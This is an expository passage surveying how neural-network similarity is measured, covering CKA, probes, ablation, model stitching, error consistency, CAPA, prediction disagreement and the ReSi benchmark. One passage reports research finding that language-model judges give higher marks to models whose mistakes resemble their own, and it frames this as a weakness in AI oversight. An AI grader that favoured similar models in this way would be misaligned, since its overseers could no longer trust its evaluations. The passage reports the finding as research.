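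### Similar representations in robust networks

Robustness can also mean resistance to adversarial changes, which are small alterations to an image chosen to make a network misclassify it. Jones and colleagues argued in 2022, based partly on CKA, that networks trained to resist such changes become highly similar to one another. In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) tested this claim with four measures and three sets of images, comparing only networks trained to the same level of robustness.

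On ImageNet-1k, representations in the layer before the final classifier became more similar as robustness increased, whether the researchers used CKA, Procrustes distance, nearest neighbours or a measure of topology. However, the class predictions of more robust networks matched less often on ordinary images.

The disagreement came from the final classifiers. Retraining them on top of the robust networks made the predictions more similar. The measures may therefore have compared the representations accurately, but they could not predict how each network's own classifier would use them. Training a new probe on each representation would avoid this problem, because the probe replaces the original classifier.

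Of the four measures, only the nearest-neighbour measure still correlated significantly with robustness on CIFAR-10 and on a 100-class version of ImageNet.

### Accuracy and behaviour in language models

Language models can have higher similarity scores on problems that most of them fail than on problems that most of them solve. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 14 language models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. They compared easy problems with hard ones for the same set of models, rather than accurate models with inaccurate ones. Averaged over 91 pairs of models, CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most four models solved and 0.830 on problems that at least ten solved.

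Neighbour overlap showed the same pattern, at 0.645 on hard problems and 0.584 on easy ones. The two groups contained 201 and 224 problems, so sample size is unlikely to explain much of the gap. But the pattern varied by subject. It was clear in science and truthfulness, almost absent in common sense and reversed in mathematics, where CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so successful models have to work alike, but they acknowledge that they proposed this explanation after seeing the result and that it needs its own test.

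CKA was also higher on problems where two models gave different answers (0.951) than on those where they gave the same answer (0.906). This comparison is less reliable because the number of problems in each group varied from pair to pair, and ordinary CKA is biased upwards when there are few inputs. The overall level of CKA is also a poor indicator of learning, since pairs of untrained models scored 0.864 and pairs of trained models scored 0.612.

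Similarity may predict some kinds of behaviour better than accuracy. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) had 23 language models play games and write together in all 276 pairings, including each model with itself. They measured similarity separately, as the average CKA over all pairs of layers on a fixed set of texts.

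In one game, a model gave a one-word hint and its partner had to guess the secret word. The most similar pair was predicted to make about 66 per cent more correct guesses than the least similar pair. More similar pairs also did better in three economic games that reward cooperation or anticipating the partner's choice, but they produced less novel writing and ideas. These relationships remained after the researchers controlled for differences in performance and model size, and the trends were consistent across four versions of CKA, two of them corrected for bias.

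These results suggest that CKA can provide information about behaviour that a difference in accuracy doesn't. They don't establish that similar representations cause cooperation, because models from the same family tend to have higher CKA and may also share training data and phrasing that make their hints easier to guess. Potter and colleagues found the strongest associations in the early layers, and suggest that similarities in how the models represent words and their meanings may be the main reason.

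## Do scores follow the effects of removing units or joining two networks?

A probe shows what a new classifier can read from a layer. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) notes that a probe may pick up features that merely correlate with the ones researchers care about. Even when it finds the right information, the network may not need that information for the task. Researchers can test this with an intervention, which changes something inside the network, such as its activations, and measures the effect on the output.

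Suppose a layer has two units that carry the same signal, the answer to a yes-or-no question, but the later layers use only the first unit because the weights from the second are zero.

| Change to the layer | Probe accuracy | Network accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| First unit deleted | 100% | 50% |
| Second unit deleted | 100% | 100% |

Neither probe accuracy nor a similarity score that ignores the order of units can identify the unit that matters. Deleting the first unit leaves the columns (0, u), where u is the signal, and deleting the second leaves (u, 0). These are the same columns in a different order, so any such score must give both damaged layers the same similarity to the intact layer. Both have a CKA of 1 with it, even though one deletion reduces the network to guessing.

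### Deleting units from image networks

Hayne, Jung and Carter (2024), in *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?*, tested similarity measures against both kinds of evidence. They deleted groups of units that they thought carried information, a procedure called ablation. According to Klabunde and colleagues, the units came from the linear layers of convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. Hayne and colleagues then compared the measures' scores with two functional changes:

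- the change in the network's own performance, which reflects the information that later layers use;
- the change in what a linear decoder could recover from the layer, which reflects the information available there.

All the measures followed the second change more closely than the first. Procrustes distance and CKA did better on average than regularised versions of CCA, which penalise large weights, but their advantage was smaller when the measures were judged against network performance.

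The two-unit example suggests that no similarity formula could fully close this gap, because a network's performance also depends on the weights of its later layers, which these measures don't use.

For their benchmark, Ding and colleagues deleted principal components from BERT and measured the damage with a probe. Given the finding above, similarity scores would probably have correlated less with damage to BERT's own predictions.

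CCA without regularisation can also give a perfect score whenever a layer has more units than there are inputs. If researchers delete 2,000 of a layer's 4,096 units and compare the damaged layer with the intact one on 1,000 images, CCA can still score the two as identical, even if the network no longer works.

Ablation has weaknesses as a ground truth too. Deleting units gives the later layers activation patterns they never received in training, which may cause some of the loss in performance. If other units carry the same information, the deletion may have little effect even though the network normally uses the deleted units. Ablation also compares a network with a damaged copy of itself, whereas researchers usually want to compare two separately trained networks.

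### Joining two networks

Stitching extends the idea of intervention to separate networks, by joining the early layers of one (the sender) to the late layers of another (the receiver):

1. Train both networks and freeze their weights.
2. Choose a layer in each, and discard the sender's layers after that point and the receiver's layers up to it.
3. Insert a small connecting map that turns the sender's activations into activations of the receiver's size.
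4. Train only the map, usually on the correct labels or on the receiver's own outputs.
5. Compare the accuracy of this hybrid with the receiver's original accuracy.

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015 to study convolutional networks. In 2021, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak used it to compare networks that shared an architecture but differed in seed or training. They argued that such networks would fail to stitch if their internal representations were very different (recounted in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025). Bansal and colleagues also proposed the "Anna Karenina" hypothesis, that all successful networks learn roughly the same internal representations.

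*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) used stitching to study how representational similarity relates to functional similarity. The networks were joined by an affine map, which is a linear map plus a constant. Klabunde and colleagues list this work among studies showing that changes to a representation can alter CKA, a measure of representational similarity, while hardly affecting function.

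Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, extended stitching to layers of different shapes and networks of different architectures. In small image networks, they could feed a late layer of one network into a much earlier layer of another and still get high accuracy. Smith and colleagues report that Hernandez and colleagues considered two explanations, either that the usual view of how networks process an input step by step is wrong, or that stitching can match representations that are not alike in the expected way.

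This result makes stitching a poor guide to layer position, since a hybrid may work well even when it joins layers from very different depths. A late layer has already separated the classes, so the map may only need to convert that layer's output into a form that the receiver's remaining layers classify correctly.

### How much can the connecting map do?

The result of a stitching test depends on which kinds of map the researchers allow. With an unlimited map, almost any layer would pass, because the map could compute the answer itself and then give the receiver an activation pattern that produces it. Even the raw image would then count as similar to a late layer.

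Researchers therefore keep the map simple. For convolutional networks, they generally use a 1 × 1 convolution, which applies the same linear map to the channels at every position in the image. Such a map between two layers, each with 64 channels and 32 × 32 positions, has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, while an unrestricted linear map between them would have about 4.3 billion. For transformers, Bansal and colleagues applied one linear map separately to each token.

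A simple map can still learn part of the task. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests measuring this by stitching from a network with random weights. If the hybrid is 70 per cent accurate with a random sender and 75 per cent accurate with a trained one, most of its accuracy doesn't depend on what the sender learned. This control serves the same purpose for stitching as shuffled inputs do for a similarity score.

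Failure is also ambiguous, since a hybrid may perform badly either because no suitable map exists or because training did not find one. Training is partly random, so repeated runs can give different results. Researchers can avoid both problems by using least squares to solve exactly for the linear map that best reproduces the receiver's activations, but that map may not be the best one for predicting the labels.

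### Stitching works better in one direction

In their comparison of image networks, Almudévar and Ortega used a precise definition of functional similarity. For networks 1 and 2, it is

F(1 → 2) = accuracy of network 1's early layers joined to network 2's late layers / accuracy of network 2

F(1, 2) = the smaller of F(1 → 2) and F(2 → 1)

Suppose network 1 is 90 per cent accurate and network 2 is 80 per cent accurate. If the hybrid that ends in network 2 reaches 80 per cent, its ratio is 1. If the hybrid that ends in network 1 reaches 72 per cent, its ratio is 0.8. The functional similarity is then 0.8, below the 0.95 that Almudévar and Ortega required for a high score.

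A high score applies only to the task and type of map tested. It does not mean that the networks give the same answer to each input, because the ratio doesn't record which inputs a hybrid gets right. The networks may also base their answers on different features.

Taking the smaller ratio matters because stitching is often asymmetric. The differences between the two directions clustered around zero, which Almudévar and Ortega attribute to neighbouring layers that are nearly identical, but many pairs had large differences. They suggest that one representation may contain all the information in the other and more. For example, a layer's input contains all the information in its output, since the layer computes the output from the input. Recovering the input from the output may be impossible if the layer has discarded information.

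Representations A and B from the earlier example, in which B keeps only the first of A's 21 directions, show why a symmetric score can't detect this. Their CKA is 0.999 whichever network is the sender. A map from A to B only has to drop twenty directions, but a map from B to A can't restore them. If A's late layers use the seventh direction to decide between two equally common answers, a hybrid that sends B's representation to those layers will do no better than guessing.

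Almudévar and Ortega found that high representational similarity makes functional similarity nearly certain, but not the reverse. This held for three types of connecting map: approximate rotations, approximate rotations with uniform scaling, and any affine map. Larger families of maps always reconstructed one layer from another at least as well as smaller ones, so two layers may look different when only rotations are allowed but almost the same when any affine map is allowed.

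The one-way result follows partly from the study's use of reconstruction to measure representational similarity. If a map reconstructs the receiver's activations perfectly, it also makes a perfect stitch, because the receiver's late layers get exactly the activations they normally would. The experiments add evidence that maps with close but imperfect reconstruction also tend to make good stitches.

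*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* reaches a related result for kernel alignment, the type of overlap on which CKA is based. It uses kernel alignment to set an upper bound on a stitched network's error on new data. The bound limits how badly well-aligned representations can stitch, but poorly aligned ones may also stitch well.

### Networks that use different features can still be stitched

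Smith and colleagues argue that a successful stitch does not show that two networks represent similar information. They trained image networks to rely on different features and then tried to join them.

They added coloured backgrounds to images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In the set they called Correlated, each digit had its own background colour, so a network could classify the images by colour or by shape. They trained one network on images where only the digit predicted the label, and another on images where only the colour did. Both networks were more than 98 per cent accurate on the Correlated images, despite using different features.

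The researchers stitched the networks at five points, training and testing the map on the Correlated images. The colour network joined successfully to the digit network at every point, and the hybrid was more accurate than the digit network alone. By the usual standard, this makes the two networks compatible.

One possible explanation is that the colour network's early layers may still have passed on information about shape that the digit network could use, even though the colour network learned to classify by colour. To test this, Smith and colleagues removed the digits. They trained a sender on plain patches of colour and joined it to a receiver trained on greyscale digits, using only colour patches to train and test the map. The receiver was 99 per cent accurate on its own digits, and the hybrid was 100 per cent accurate on the colours at every stitching point.

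They then replaced the sender with random numbers. For each of ten classes, they drew a random vector and generated 6,000 points by adding noise to it. The map could connect these points to the digit network with full compatibility.

To see why this is possible just before the final classifier, let m₁ to m₁₀ be the ten centres, and let t₁ to t₁₀ be vectors that the classifier assigns to the corresponding classes. If the centres are linearly independent, as ten random vectors in a wide layer almost always are, some linear map sends each mᵢ to tᵢ. If the clusters are tight enough, the points around each centre land close to tᵢ and get the same label. The argument depends only on the clusters being separate, not on what they represent.

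Smith and colleagues also attribute their results to well-clustered representations. Stitching accuracy fell when they made the clusters harder to separate by adding more noise around their centres. In another experiment, they stitched a digit network to itself but shifted the labels by one, so that the hybrid had to classify a 0 as a 1. This also worked, especially in the later layers, with the receiver using the representation of one digit to give the label of another.

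### Larger networks and other types of data

Smith and colleagues repeated the test with ResNet-50, a larger image network. Networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs tend to rely on texture. Training on Stylized ImageNet, in which local texture no longer predicts the label, forces a network to rely more on shape. The researchers also joined an ImageNet network to one that identified ten bird species from images of the sound frequencies in their songs, and gave the joined network photographs from ten ImageNet classes.

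The table gives each hybrid's accuracy at four of the six stitching points. The last column is the accuracy the hybrid had to match.

| Sender → receiver | Before block 1 | Before block 3 | Before block 5 | Before classifier | To match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet → Stylized | 58.4% | 61.5% | 70.4% | 74.3% | 60.2% |
| Stylized → ImageNet | 10.6% | 17.6% | 45.5% | 49.2% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet, ten classes → birdsong | 15.4% | 25.0% | 75.6% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
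| Clustered noise → ImageNet | 4.8% | 96.6% | 100% | 100% | 76.1% |

Stitching failed for some pairs. The shape-based network never reached the required accuracy as a sender to the ImageNet network, perhaps because it was already a weaker classifier. Stitching noise also failed before the first two blocks, but Smith and colleagues trained each map for only 20 epochs without tuning and suspect that longer training might have helped. They ran most of these larger experiments once and treat them as supporting evidence for the controlled tests with digits.

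The experiments with noise, birdsong and colour patches also depart from the usual procedure, in which the map is trained on a task that both networks can already perform. In these experiments, the map is trained with labels that match each colour or photograph to a digit or bird. A defender of stitching could object that the method was never meant for such pairs. But the first experiment, with the Correlated images, followed the usual procedure, and stitching still made the colour and digit networks appear compatible. Leakage may explain that result, but the later experiments show that stitching can succeed without it.

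The results also undermine using stitching to judge which of two representations is better. That use assumes that when a hybrid beats the receiver, the sender has the better representation. But the hybrid beat the digit network when the colour network was the sender, and at some layers it beat the colour network when they swapped roles. Stitching a network to itself could also raise its accuracy, so the map did more than translate between coordinates.

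This limits the use of stitching as a ground truth for similarity measures. A low score for the colour and digit networks would be correct, because they use different features, but a test based on stitched accuracy would count it as an error.

### A stricter way to train the map

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) responds to these experiments. It argues that the failure occurs because standard stitching does not account for invariances, the changes to an input that a network ignores. For instance, the colour network ignores a digit's shape, and the digit network ignores the background.

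The paper also criticises the usual ways of training the map. Training it on the correct labels or on the receiver's outputs can be too lenient, because the map may exploit irregularities in how the networks make decisions. Training it to reproduce the receiver's activations at the join can be too strict, because this penalises errors that have no effect later. In the two-unit layer at the start of this section, it would penalise a map for getting the second unit wrong even though no later layer uses that unit.

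The proposed alternative, functional latent alignment, trains the hybrid to imitate the receiver's internal processing from the join to the layer before the final classifier. This objective should be harder to meet using only information about classes. A sender that detects only colour could reproduce the average activations for a 7, but not the differences between one handwritten 7 and another. The test may still be easy to pass near the end of a network, where a good classifier has removed many of those differences.

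Changing the test images would show more directly which feature the hybrid uses. If the background of a 7 is changed from its usual colour to the colour that normally goes with a 3, the digit network should still classify the image as a 7, while a hybrid that relies on colour should classify it as a 3. The Correlated images never contain such a conflict, so high accuracy on them can't show which feature the hybrid relies on.

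## How is agreement between two networks' predictions measured?

The accuracy of a probe, a damaged network or a stitched hybrid is a single number for a whole test set, so it can't show whether two equally accurate networks fail on the same inputs. To find out, researchers compare the networks' answers on each input.

### From accuracy to probabilities

Klabunde and colleagues sort measures of functional similarity by how much of the output they use. Three common ones, from coarse to fine, are

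accuracy difference = |accuracy of network 1 − accuracy of network 2|

disagreement = share of inputs for which the predicted classes differ

Jensen–Shannon divergence = average over inputs of ½ KL(p₁ ‖ m) + ½ KL(p₂ ‖ m)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two networks give to each class for one input, m is the average of p₁ and p₂, and KL(p ‖ m) is the sum of p log(p/m) over the classes. The divergence is 0 when the two networks give identical probabilities, and its maximum is about 0.69 with natural logarithms.

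Disagreement can be measured without correct labels, but its possible range depends on the networks' error rates. Two networks with error rates of 5 per cent can disagree on at most 10 per cent of inputs. If the error rates are 5 and 40 per cent, they must disagree on between 35 and 45 per cent. Some researchers therefore rescale disagreement so that the possible range runs from 0 to 1, and a disagreement of 37 per cent in the second case becomes 0.2.

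Predicted classes also hide how confident each network is. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, give two examples with two possible answers, for which the divergence works out as follows:

| Network 1 | Network 2 | Same answer? | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49, 0.51 | 0.51, 0.49 | No | 0.0002 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.51, 0.49 | Yes | 0.19 |

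The first pair disagrees even though the two networks' probabilities are almost the same, and the second agrees even though one network gives its prediction a probability near 1 and the other a probability near chance.

Measures such as CKA are unsuitable for comparing outputs because they ignore the order of the columns, and each column of an output stands for a particular class. If one network labels every cat and dog correctly and another swaps the two labels, the pair would still get a perfect CKA score.

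### Correcting agreement for chance

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) examines whether image networks and people use the same strategy to recognise objects. Its measure, error consistency, records only whether each answer is right or wrong, then corrects for chance agreement.

Let p₁ and p₂ be the accuracies of two networks. If their errors are independent, both are right on a share p₁p₂ of the inputs and both are wrong on a share (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), so

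expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

The observed agreement is the share of inputs on which both are right or both are wrong. Error consistency is the excess over chance, divided by the largest excess possible:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

This is Cohen's kappa, an older statistic for comparing human raters. It is 1 if the networks fail on exactly the same inputs, 0 if they share only as many errors as chance predicts, and negative if they share fewer. The correction can change the conclusion completely, as two pairs of networks tested on 100 inputs show:

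| | Both networks 90% accurate | Both networks 60% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81 | 51 |
| Only network 1 right | 9 | 9 |
| Only network 2 right | 9 | 9 |
| Both wrong | 1 | 31 |
| Observed agreement | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Expected agreement | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| κ | 0 | 0.625 |

The accurate networks share one error, exactly as many as chance predicts. The less accurate ones share 31, when chance predicts 16.

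Geirhos and colleagues compared people with sixteen convolutional networks on altered images, such as outlines and silhouettes. The networks agreed with one another more than the people did. The highest κ was 0.793, between an 18-layer network and a 121-layer network from different families. On images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, κ averaged 0.331 between two people but only 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50.

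They also tested CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the visual system. It had the best score at the time on Brain-Score, a benchmark that includes similarity to brain recordings, but it did not make human-like mistakes. Its κ was 0.066 with people and 0.711 with ResNet-50.

Geirhos and colleagues call shared errors a necessary but not sufficient condition for a shared strategy. Quicksort and Mergesort are different algorithms that always return the same sorted list, so you can't distinguish them by comparing their outputs. The condition is necessary only if errors come from the strategy itself, because two people who use the same method of long division may still make mistakes on different problems.

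### Noise, unequal accuracy and different wrong answers

A few inputs can change κ considerably, especially when the networks are accurate and so make few errors. If the two 90 per cent accurate networks had shared two errors instead of one, with the same accuracies, κ would have risen from 0 to 0.11. One more shared error would have raised κ for the 60 per cent accurate pair only from 0.625 to 0.67.

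Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, simulated pairs with a true κ of 0.5 and found that the 95 per cent confidence interval was about 0.2 wide even with 400 inputs. They then reanalysed a comparison of 52 image networks with people. People still agreed more with one another than with networks, but every network's confidence interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. In Brain-Score's ranking by error consistency with people, any of the top ten networks except the first could have been second. Klein and colleagues recommend using at least 1,000 inputs, hard enough that accuracy is around 75 per cent and no higher than 90.

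κ is easiest to interpret when both networks are equally accurate. Klein and colleagues prove that it then equals the share of responses that one network would have to copy from the other, if it produced the rest independently with the same accuracy. The 60 per cent accurate pair fits this model, since copying 62.5 per cent of responses and matching 52 per cent of the others by chance gives an agreement of 0.625 + 0.375 × 0.52 = 0.82.

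Unequal accuracies limit how high κ can go. If one network is 90 per cent accurate and the other 60 per cent, they can agree on at most 70 per cent of inputs. The expected agreement is 58 per cent, so κ can't exceed 0.12/0.42, or 0.29, even if the weaker network fails on every input that the stronger one gets wrong. If one network makes no errors, κ is 0 whatever the other's accuracy. A low κ may therefore mainly reflect a difference in accuracy.

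Error consistency also does not depend on which wrong answer a network gives. Two networks that fail on the same 40 of 100 multiple-choice questions have a κ of 1, even if they choose different wrong options on all 40.

### A version for language models

Goel and colleagues extended error consistency to distinguish between wrong answers and to use the models' probabilities. Their measure, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), has the same form as κ but defines both kinds of agreement differently. For multiple-choice questions,

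observed = average over questions of Σ p₁(o) × p₂(o), summed over the options o

expected = q₁q₂ + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) × average of 1/(number of options − 1)

where q₁ and q₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. The last factor is the chance that two models that are both wrong pick the same wrong option.

Suppose again that two models fail on the same 40 of 100 questions, but each question now has four options and each model gives its chosen answer a probability of 1. The expected agreement is 0.36 + 0.16/3, or 0.41. CAPA is 1 if the models always choose the same wrong option, 0.55 if they match on a third of their errors, as expected if they choose among the wrong options at random, and 0.32 if they never match. Error consistency is 1 in all three cases.

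Using probabilities makes CAPA harder to interpret because uncertainty lowers the observed agreement, which is the chance that two models would give the same answer if each drew one at random from its own probabilities. Suppose two identical models give the correct option a probability of 0.6 on every two-option question. The observed and expected agreement are both 0.52, so CAPA is 0, even though the Jensen–Shannon divergence is also 0, which means the outputs are identical. CAPA measures variation that the models share from question to question, and here their probabilities for the correct option are the same on every question.

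### Language models that make the same mistakes

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 language models on two collections of difficult questions. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. More capable models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of it. This is evidence that behaviour is converging, and unlike the evidence on representations, it doesn't depend on the chance level of CKA or the number of neighbours.

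CAPA also predicted how language models graded written answers outside the test itself. Nine models judged the answers of 39 others and gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. This remained true after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 depending on the judge.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a simpler measure, which is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one set of four-option questions, models choosing wrong answers at random would match 33 per cent of the time, but two closely related Llama models matched 97 per cent of the time. Models from the same developer matched more often, and so did more accurate models.

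*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was correct on 98.4 per cent of questions, but a majority vote was correct on only 84.3 per cent, less than the best single model's 90.5 per cent. Similar training data, a tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key can each contribute to such figures, even if the models don't reason in the same way.

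Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked 15 language models to judge whether claims were true. They measured how often two models both accepted a false claim, which depends on their error rates e₁ and e₂ and the correlation ρ between their errors:

joint error = e₁e₂ + ρ √(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

If two models each accept 20 per cent of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept the same false claim 4 per cent of the time. A correlation of ρ = 0.25 between their errors, the reported average, doubles this to 8 per cent. When the two error rates are equal, ρ equals κ.

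### How often do retrained copies disagree?

Comparisons of behaviour also need a baseline from networks that differ only in their random seed. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of image networks with the same architecture and data but different starting weights or a different order of training examples. They counted how often each pair disagreed on new images.

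Two networks that each have an error rate of 10 per cent could disagree on anything from 0 to 20 per cent of images. In the experiments, the error rate was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement, so copies with a 10 per cent error rate would disagree on about 8 to 10 per cent of images. This pattern roughly held even for networks that got half of the images wrong.

Jiang and colleagues prove that, on average over training runs, the disagreement rate between two runs equals the error rate of a single run if the runs are well calibrated as a group, meaning that the share of runs voting for a class matches how often that class is correct. If, for each image in a set, 70 per cent of runs say "cat" and 30 per cent say "dog", two runs chosen at random disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.42. If the votes are calibrated, 70 per cent of the images are cats and 30 per cent are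 dogs, so a random run is wrong with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, which is also 0.42.

Calibration is not guaranteed, however. The equality failed when networks pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on photographs were tested on cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, found that calibration can get worse as disagreement rises, which is when an estimate of the error rate would be most useful. Checking calibration on new data also requires labels, which the method was meant to avoid needing.

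The equality can be used to estimate roughly how consistent the errors of retrained copies are. If two copies each have an error rate of 10 per cent and disagree on 10 per cent of the inputs in a two-class task, they share half of their errors, and κ is (0.90 − 0.82)/0.18, or 0.44. With more classes, κ is at least that high, because some of the disagreements may be between two wrong answers. The copies have the same accuracy but give different predictions on a tenth of the inputs, so it would be a mistake to infer from equal accuracy that they behave identically, or to treat every change of seed as harmless in a test.

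### Do representation scores follow disagreement?

Barannikov and colleagues made an early direct comparison in 2022, using a distance called representation topology divergence (RTD). It measures how differently two representations group the same inputs into clusters. As Klabunde and colleagues describe it, the calculation has five steps:

1. Compute the distances between all pairs of inputs in each representation, and scale them so that the 90th percentile is 1.
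2. Choose a threshold, link every two inputs that are closer than this in representation X, and count the separate clusters.
3. Repeat the count after also linking inputs that are closer than the threshold in representation Y.
4. Vary the threshold, and add up the lengths of the intervals over which a difference between the two sets of clusters persists.
5. Swap X and Y, repeat the calculation, and average the two results.

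Suppose two groups of images join into one cluster at a threshold of 1.0 in X but at 0.4 in Y. Between these thresholds, the groups are separate in X alone but joined by the combined links, which adds 0.6 to the total in step 4. After the swap, the groups join at 0.4 both in Y alone and in the combined links, so nothing is added. The average of the two results is 0.3. In practice, researchers average the result over several random samples of inputs.

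The survey *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023) reports that RTD between trained networks correlated well with how much their predictions disagreed, but says more experiments are needed to understand this relationship. *Symmetric Divergence and Normalized Similarity* (2026) notes that RTD has no upper limit and depends on the number of inputs, and proposes a normalised alternative. The same RTD value may therefore correspond to different levels of disagreement in different experiments.

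Differences in accuracy can also produce a correlation with disagreement. A network with an error rate of 40 per cent must often disagree with one whose error rate is 5 per cent. Across a group of networks with such different accuracies, a similarity measure could correlate with disagreement even if it detected only how well each network had been trained, and not which inputs it gets wrong. Error consistency doesn't fully solve this problem, because unequal accuracies also limit the values κ can take. Comparing networks of similar accuracy is safer, but they need to make enough errors for their disagreements to vary. If every network is 99 per cent accurate, no pair can disagree on more than 2 per cent of inputs, and a weak correlation is little evidence against the measure.

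Later results do not all show that networks with higher similarity scores make matching predictions more often. In the robust ImageNet networks described earlier, similarity scores rose while predictions matched less often. Usama and Chang found higher CKA between language models on problems where the models' answers differed, although small samples may have inflated it. The ReSi benchmark tests the relationship with many more measures and networks.

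### Is agreement a fair target for a hidden layer?

Suppose two networks have identical last hidden layers, in which one unit measures how cat-like an image is. The first network's classifier outputs "cat" when the activation is above 0.5, and the second's when it is above 0.6. If the activation falls between these values for 10 per cent of images, the networks disagree on those images. Every similarity measure will correctly give the two layers a perfect score, but a test based on disagreement will count that score as a failure of the measure.

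The classifiers can also hide differences between the networks. If both classifiers give no weight to a group of units, those units can differ completely without affecting any prediction, and a similarity measure that detects the difference would look too sensitive.

A third difficulty is that a predicted class changes abruptly. The first network's answer changes when an image's activation moves from 0.49 to 0.51, but not when it moves from 0.51 to 0.99. Similarity scores usually average over all inputs, so a few small movements across a boundary hardly affect them. Jensen–Shannon divergence is a better target in this respect because it compares probabilities, which change gradually, but those probabilities still depend on the classifier.

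Prediction agreement is an even less direct check on similarity scores from earlier layers, because all the later layers also affect the predictions. Two networks may differ at layer 3 and compensate at layer 4, or match at layer 3 and diverge afterwards.

Researchers can reduce the classifier's influence by training the same kind of probe on a layer of each network and comparing the probes' answers input by input. Gorbett and colleagues did something similar with language models, training probes on the models' activations to recognise true claims. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.28 for the probes and 0.25 for the models' own answers. The share of false claims that both accepted was lower for the probes, at 9.1 per cent compared with 13.3 per cent for the answers, but only because the probes were more accurate.

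Shared errors therefore seem to arise partly before the final step from activations to answers. The probes may also make similar mistakes because they learned from similar labelled claims. Gorbett and colleagues did not test whether models with more similar representations had more strongly correlated errors. Comparing a similarity score with the κ of matched probes across many pairs of models would be a fairer test of the score than comparing it with the models' own predictions. The result would still apply only to the information the probes were trained to read.

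## Which measures do best across a large benchmark?

Most of the tests so far compared a few measures on one or two kinds of network. The ReSi benchmark, by Klabunde and colleagues, applies six tests to 24 measures, using 14 architectures and seven datasets. Four of the architectures are graph neural networks, which classify items connected by links, such as papers that cite one another. Three are language models: BERT, a variant called ALBERT whose layers share weights, and SmolLM2, which has 1.7 billion parameters. The other seven are image networks (three ResNets, two VGGs and two vision transformers).

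### Six tests

| Test | How the networks differ | What a good measure should do |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | Seed | Score pairs lower when their accuracies differ more |
| Output difference | Seed | Score pairs lower when their outputs differ more |
| Random labels | Share of random labels in training | Score pairs within a group higher than pairs between groups |
| Shortcuts | How reliably an added clue gives away the label | Same |
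| Augmentation | Amount of distortion in the training data | Same |
| Layer monotonicity | Layers of a single network | Score layers lower when they are further apart |

The accuracy and output tests use grounding by prediction, as Ding and colleagues did. For each architecture and dataset, the researchers trained ten networks with different seeds, giving 45 pairs. They report Spearman's rho between the similarity scores and the differences in accuracy, predicted classes or output probabilities. Here, a positive rho means more similar representations go with smaller differences.

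The other tests use grounding by design. For random labels, shortcuts and augmentation, each group contains five networks with different seeds:

- **Random labels.** A network can learn random labels only by memorising them. The image networks had none, half or three quarters of their labels randomised. For BERT and ALBERT, the shares were none, three quarters and all, and the random labels came from a new set of five that had nothing to do with the text.
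- **Shortcuts.** The researchers added a small coloured dot to each image, an extra token to each sentence or extra features to each item in a graph. The clue always matched the correct label in one group, was uninformative in another and was partly reliable in a third. All networks then received test data with random clues. A network that relies on the dot should group these images by colour, while one that ignores it should group them by content.
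- **Augmentation.** Some groups trained on noisy images, sentences with replaced, deleted or swapped words, or graphs with missing links. The researchers compared all the groups on undistorted data.

In the layer test, any two layers must be at least as similar as any pair that encloses them. For example, layers 2 and 3 must be at least as similar as layers 1 and 4. The other five tests use only the last hidden layer.

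Before scoring the measures, the researchers checked that the groups differed in accuracy and removed any that overlapped. They excluded the vision transformers from the augmentation test for this reason.

### Scoring two groups of five by hand

Suppose five networks learned correct labels and five learned random ones. Each group has 10 pairs of networks, and another 25 pairs have one network from each group.

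A group's score is the area under the precision-recall curve. To compute it, the group's 10 pairs are ranked together with the 25 connecting pairs, from most to least similar. For each within-group pair, we take the share of pairs up to and including it that are within-group, and the score is the average of these ten shares. The score is 1 if the within-group pairs all come first. If they all come last, the shares are 1/26, 2/27 and so on up to 10/35, and the score is 0.17.

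The benchmark also reports a conformity rate, the proportion of comparisons in which a within-group pair has the higher score. The published figures fit a calculation that averages over the groups:

| Pattern of similarity scores | Correct-label group | Random-label group | Average | Conformity rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups separate perfectly | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only correct-label networks resemble one another | 1 | 0.17 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
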